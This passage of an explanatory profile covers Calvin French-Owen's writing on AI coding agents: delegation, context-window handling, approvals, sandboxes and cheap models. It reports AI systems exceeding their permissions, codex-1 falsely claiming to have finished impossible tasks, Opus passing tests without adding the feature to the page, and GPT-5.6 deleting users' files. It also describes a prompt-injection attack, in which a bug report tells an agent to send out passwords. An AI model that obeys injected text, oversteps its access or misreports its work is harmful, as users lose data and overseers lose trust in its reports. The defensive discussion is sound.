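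They do make his division between practical and theoretical risks look dated. A model knowingly exceeding its permissions is no longer a theoretical risk, but it doesn't fit easily among his practical ones, because the model isn't carrying out a malicious user's request.

### The three-way race

In the essay, French-Owen described the path to artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people across most kinds of work, as "a three-horse race right now" between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He expected OpenAI to draw on its consumer business, Anthropic on its business customers, and Google on its infrastructure and data. In a footnote, he named possible challengers that he thought had some catching up to do: Meta, which had just made some big hires; Elon Musk's xAI, which had released Grok 4; and the startups of Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever, two former OpenAI leaders.

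The three companies he named as leaders still make the strongest publicly available models as of December 2026. Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* notes that the White House circulated a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in 2026, so it seems to have seen the field similarly.

He missed the strongest challenge, which came from China. In July 2026, Willison wrote that Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, had shown that such models could stand "toe-to-toe" with the best closed ones. By December the best Chinese models were some months behind again, but that is still close enough that naming only American challengers now looks like the forecast's main mistake.

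## His writing on coding agents since 2025

French-Owen began writing about AI coding tools in February 2025, while he still worked at OpenAI. His essays are practical notes from his daily use of the tools, and he expects the essays to become outdated quickly. Over 18 months he gave models more and more of his programming, but not all of it.

### Handing over more of the work

In "How much of a manager are you?" (February 2025), French-Owen tried to explain why some engineers loved language models and others thought they were trash. A mentor had once told him that a manager should decide what to build and leave the engineers to work out how. He thought using a model was much the same, so it would satisfy people who cared mainly about the result but often not those who cared how the code worked. He had been building web apps on the side with Cursor and Anthropic's Sonnet 3.5, sometimes by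 dictation, and hardly looked at the code.

He trusted models this far only where mistakes would do little harm, as in tests, documentation and one-off scripts. He considered mistakes more serious in database migrations, core data models and large code reorganizations. He wrote that most models couldn't think carefully about race conditions, which are bugs that depend on timing. For example, two withdrawals might each read a balance of $100 before either subtracts $80, so both go through. He wouldn't leave system design to a model either. Later that month, he added that most people probably wouldn't trust a model with a credit card.

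By September 2025 he had changed his mind about race conditions. In "You Still Need to Think", he wrote that models handled them "remarkably well" when they had a clear plan to follow. He divided programming into four jobs and guessed that models were best at writing code, then at checking it, then at planning, and worst at supplying the right context. Context might include knowing that an important customer relies on an odd feature, or that another team is about to retire a database. Such facts are often missing from the code, so he thought people could still add the most value by supplying them.

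In *Coding Agents in Feb 2026*, he reported that he no longer read every line of every pull request. He spot-checked the code, checked that he understood its overall structure, and relied on other agents to find subtle bugs, which he thought they did far better than he could. He had also gradually automated most of the process. He began with a command that saved a change, then added one that carried out a single stage of a written plan, and then one that went through all the stages. The last command sent the finished work to GitHub, waited for the automated tests, had an agent fix any bugs the review tools reported, and repeated this until nothing was left to fix. He doubted that he could have automated the whole process from the start.

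That is a big change in a year, but he was working alone on new codebases much smaller than any he had worked on in production. By his own standard of 2025, many of his mistakes probably still had minor consequences. His opinion of the models had also improved unevenly. He complained that Anthropic's Opus model left race conditions that were hard to spot. His view of their ability to design systems had barely changed, and in *We're All Addicted To Claude Code* (2026), an episode of Y Combinator's Lightcone podcast, he said that models were still weak at judging the right architecture.

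### Claude Code for planning, Codex for code

After leaving OpenAI, French-Owen spent a few weeks with Claude Code to find out why programmers enjoyed it so much. In "The Coding Agent Metagame" (August 2025), he credited much of its appeal to its harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions, memory and permissions. Users can change much of the harness themselves. When Claude Code did something wrong, he asked himself what he could have set up better instead of blaming the tool.

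He also liked its to-do list, which let him see what the agent had finished. The cloud version of Codex had shown users the agent's terminal commands, which he admitted were much harder to follow. He wasn't sure whether all the customizing made anyone more productive or was just fun.

By February 2026 he was using both Claude Code and Codex every day. He used Claude Code to plan, to explain how code worked, and to operate other tools on his laptop. When he left something out of a plan, Anthropic's Opus model often pointed it out. But he had Codex write all his code because its code had fewer bugs. Opus would frequently build a new part of a web page, pass the tests for it, and never add it to the page. He wrote that if he could afford only one, he would probably pick Codex.

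Claude Code had replaced Cursor as French-Owen's main tool, but he said on Lightcone that his choice changed every few months, and he was paying Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor at the same time. In August 2026 he was still using the most expensive models from both Anthropic and OpenAI for coding, so press claims that he had "switched sides" are wrong.

His verdict on bugs comes from experience, and he gives no counts. He thought the difference was negligible until he had seen enough automated reviews from Codex and from Bugbot, Cursor's review tool. Codex's reviews may be weak evidence, since a model can miss the kinds of mistakes it makes. Bugbot, made by another company, is a better check. He also linked to three other heavy users who seemed to agree.

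A translated transcript of the Lightcone interview attributes a host's remark to French-Owen. It has him saying he has been using Claude Code for nine days, which can't be true given what he wrote the previous August. In Y Combinator's original, one of the hosts describes nine days of coding after a ten-year break, compares it to getting a bionic knee, and then asks French-Owen for his view. A listener's timestamped notes, *We're All Addicted To Claude Code* (2026), identify the host as Garry Tan, Y Combinator's chief executive.

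### Two ways around the context window

French-Owen's main complaint about Codex in February 2026 was that it was slow. He blamed this mostly on how it handled its context window, which has to hold the user's request, the files the agent has opened, the output of its commands and the model's reasoning. In June 2026 he put the window's size at about 200,000 tokens for Codex and a million for Opus. If an agent never opens a relevant file, the model has no information about what is missing.

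The quality of a model's work can also drop well before the context window is full. On Lightcone, French-Owen compared this to a student who has five minutes left and half the exam still to do. As a more technical explanation, he said the internet has many examples of which sentence comes next, but far fewer in which the right next step depends on something 60,000 tokens earlier. He therefore cleared the window when it was about half full, and had agents keep their plans in files so that a new session could continue the work.

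In "The Oracle and the Firm" (June 2026), French-Owen compared how OpenAI and Anthropic get around the limit. Codex mostly keeps one long thread and shortens it by compaction. Simple ways to do this include having a model summarize the thread in, say, 1,000 tokens, or deleting whole categories of material, such as the output of old commands. The most recent messages can stay as they are. Codex runs compaction on OpenAI's servers, so the company can improve it without users updating anything. He called this approach the oracle because a single thread keeps track of everything.

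Claude Code relies more on sub-agents, which are separate model sessions that each do part of a task in their own context window and return the results. To search a codebase, for instance, it runs sub-agents on Haiku, a small, fast model. He compared this to a firm, where each employee sees only some of the information and passes on what seems useful. The sub-agents work in parallel, so Claude Code feels faster. He suspected it also costs more, because sub-agents that don't share information may search the same files.

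He thought sub-agents could also explain why a friend had found Anthropic's models more likely to misreport facts. Suppose a developer asks whether it is safe to delete an old billing function, and the main agent sends a sub-agent to find out what uses it. The sub-agent reads 60 files and finds that none of the website's pages use the function, but a script that sends monthly invoices does. It treats the script as a side issue and reports only that no page uses the function. Because the main agent has never seen the script, it tells the developer that nothing uses the function. If the developer then deletes it, the next month's invoices won't go out.

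In a single thread, the script would still be in the model's context window when it answered, unless compaction had removed it. French-Owen thought compaction was less likely to lose such a fact because the model does less work to choose what to keep.

French-Owen inferred this from using the products, and he had used Anthropic's new Fable 5 model for only about a day. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max confirms the part about compaction, but he only assumes that Anthropic trained its models to rely on delegation. Misreporting can also have other causes, as with codex-1's early false reports of finishing impossible tasks. He didn't run a fair test, which would give one model the same questions with sub-agents switched on and off and count the wrong answers.

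In February, he said the best thing OpenAI could do for its models was to teach them to delegate to sub-agents. If his June argument about how facts get lost is right, delegating would make Codex faster but less reliable about details. He expected the two companies to end up combining both methods.

### Why he kept approvals on

In February 2026 French-Owen saw two obstacles to running agents around the clock. One was coordinating work across context windows. An agent can't keep compacting its context forever, because each round may lose something it needs, and dividing the work among agents leaves each with only part of the information. He thought Cursor was making progress on this problem with large groups of agents.

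The other obstacle was prompt injection, which made him wary of letting an agent act without asking for permission, often called "YOLO mode". One of the Lightcone hosts said he always turned permission requests off, and that about half of Y Combinator's engineers did too. French-Owen preferred to approve a limited set of commands in advance.

An agent that fixes bugs reported on a public website illustrates the danger. Anyone can file a report there with instructions to send the company's passwords to a stranger. A user who is watching can refuse the command, but if the user is asleep and approvals are off, the agent may run it.

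French-Owen said on Lightcone that, while the team was building Codex, its product manager wrote a bug report containing an obvious prompt injection and asked the model to fix the bug. The manager expected the attack to fail, but it worked immediately. French-Owen didn't say whether this happened before OpenAI trained codex-1 to resist such attacks.

In OpenAI's tests, codex-1 resisted 98 percent of attacks, but even that isn't good enough for an agent that works unsupervised for long periods. If the agent faced 50 attacks, each with an independent 2 percent chance of working, the chance of at least one succeeding would be about 64 percent.

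Approvals also protect users from ordinary mistakes. In July 2026, Willison quoted a statement about reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files. This happened most often when users gave Codex full access and ran it without a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent can reach.

French-Owen found sandboxes harder to set up than they should be. They also offer little protection if the agent has both private data and open access to the internet, since a malicious instruction can still make it send the data out. He wanted a short list of permissions and websites he could safely allow. In November 2026, Willison described sandboxes that come close to this. They let users choose exactly which sites an agent's code can contact, and they can log in to services without showing the agent the password. These controls don't stop a model from following a malicious instruction,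 but they limit the damage.

### The case for cheap models

In "Small Models Have Arrived" (August 2026), French-Owen described using GPT-5.6 Luna, a fast, cheap model from OpenAI, for a few weeks. In one test, he had a model research his interests, search the web and build him a page with the day's news. Each run cost about $0.10 with Luna, down from about $1 with earlier models, and he thought the results were pretty decent.

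A new page every day would therefore cost $30 a month at the old price and $3 at the new one. He considered $30 far too much to charge for a consumer app, and thought such costs explained why investors were seeing so few consumer AI companies. Companies like Google and Facebook could attract huge numbers of users cheaply and sell advertising later, but an AI company has to pay for every request.

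If each user costs $3 a month, a paid news app looks possible. A free one is still difficult, because a million users would cost $3 million a month before the company sold any advertising.

He expected cheap models to matter even more in business. Peter Reinhardt, his Segment co-founder, had told him that about 95 percent of his work running several companies consisted of joining calls, nudging people and keeping things moving. French-Owen concluded that demand for fast, cheap and good-enough models was about to rise sharply. He also expected demand for the best models to keep growing in fields that need breakthroughs, such as science and engineering.

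Reinhardt's figure is one executive's rough estimate, and people may not respond to a nudge from a cheap model as they do to one from their boss. French-Owen acknowledged that businesses would first need new harnesses, clear permissions and protection from prompt injection. Prompt injection may be even harder to prevent in office work than in coding, because an assistant that handles email reads messages from strangers all day.

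He had already suggested one use for small models when the hosts of Lightcone asked how he would rebuild Segment. He said the value of writing integrations, the work Segment was founded on, had "dropped to zero" because a coding agent could now write them to order, but that keeping the data flowing reliably was still worth paying for. He would add small agents that used the data to decide, for example, which emails a customer should get or what they should see when they first log in.

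### What he is building

In January 2026 French-Owen mentioned that he was working on an app called Tacit, but he didn't explain what it did. The next month he said on Lightcone that he was building systems that use agents for work other than coding. In a July essay he referred to "potential customers", so he evidently hoped to sell something. In his essays up to the end of August, he didn't name a company or say whether the project was still Tacit.

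His biography for a May 2026 AI Council talk, *Calvin French-Owen on the Future of Agentic Coding*, says only that he is "currently exploring new ideas in AI". The conference's event page also calls him "Creator of Codex", which gives him too much credit, since a team of about 17 built it.

The July essay, "Durable Objects are Made for Agents", is about a Cloudflare service he had been building on for several months. A Durable Object is a small program with its own database. It runs one piece of code at a time and costs almost nothing when idle, so a developer can give every agent its own. French-Owen paid about $10 a month to run a fair number of agents, and thought Amazon's cloud would have cost 10 to 50 times as much. The design partly resembles that of Centrifuge, his team's delivery system at Segment, in which only one process wrote to each database.

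He still had timing problems. In a few cases, code written by his agents left users' requests hanging for tens of seconds, partly because of an issue that Cloudflare has since fixed. For instance, a program could hold up everyone connected to it by waiting for a language model's reply before saving its data.

French-Owen discloses two investments in the essay: a small holding of Cloudflare shares and a small angel investment in Restate, a startup whose software offers a similar service. The disclosures matter because he praises both companies, but he also describes Cloudflare's drawbacks at length, including one that affects his own plans. Many of his potential customers want to run his software in their own cloud accounts, which makes Cloudflare "a bit of a non-starter" for them. He had started using Restate on Amazon's cloud.
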